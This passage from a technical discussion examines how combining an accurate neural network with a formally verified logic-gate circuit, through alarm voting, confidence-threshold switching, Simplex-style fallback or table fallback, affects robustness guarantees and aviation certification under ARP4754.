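The guarantee covers only that property. The combined system may raise false alarms that the circuit alone would not, and below three thresholds a tiny change in a reading can still flip the network's output. To guarantee that the alarm stays off in some region, the system would have to sound it only when both models trigger it, but it would then lose the guarantee that the alarm sounds.

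When either model can raise the alarm, the effect on accuracy depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the accurate network misses 1% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases, while the circuit misses 5% and raises false alarms in 3%. If their mistakes are independent, the pair misses only 0.05% of failures but raises false alarms in almost 4% of normal cases. If the mistakes overlap completely, the pair still misses 1% and raises false alarms in 3%. Two models that learned from the same data and read the same sensor will share many mistakes, so the real benefit is probably much smaller than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

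Another design uses the verified circuit when its confidence exceeds a threshold κ and the accurate network otherwise. A proof of global robustness for the circuit doesn't automatically cover the combined system, because an input with confidence just above κ may have a similar neighbour just below it, and the network could give that neighbour a different label.

A proof with two thresholds would close this gap. Engineers would have to show that if the circuit's confidence on one input exceeds a threshold higher than κ, every similar input gets the same label with confidence above κ. The circuit would then label all of these inputs itself, and the guarantee would hold for the whole system. The guarantee would apply only to inputs above the higher threshold, so engineers would also need to measure how many real inputs qualify.

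Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a fallback design for controllers called Simplex. A complex controller runs the machine in normal operation. A monitor hands control to a simple, verified controller before the machine reaches a state that the simple one could not recover from. The machine stays safe whatever the complex controller does, provided that the monitor switches in time and the fallback can recover from every state in its region. Proving this requires a model of the machine's physics. Some systems also lack a safe fallback. An aircraft, for example, can't stop in the air the way a car can pull over.

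Engineers can also keep a trusted method for use only on inputs where a proof fails. Mathieu Damour and colleagues (2021) designed an aircraft collision-avoidance system that replaces very large tables of advisories with compact neural networks. Where they could not prove that a network's advice was acceptable, the system uses the original table. A similar design could help with logic gate networks whose proofs time out, if engineers divide the inputs into regions and verify each region separately.

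Aviation practice already allows such pairs. The standard for aircraft systems, ARP4754, lets a developer build one part of a level A function to level C if an independent part meets level A. An accurate network could therefore contribute to a critical function if a level A monitor supervised it. However, the 2025 draft for machine learning limits every trained model to level C, so a trained gate network could not be that monitor, even with a proof. The monitor would have to be conventional software or hardware.
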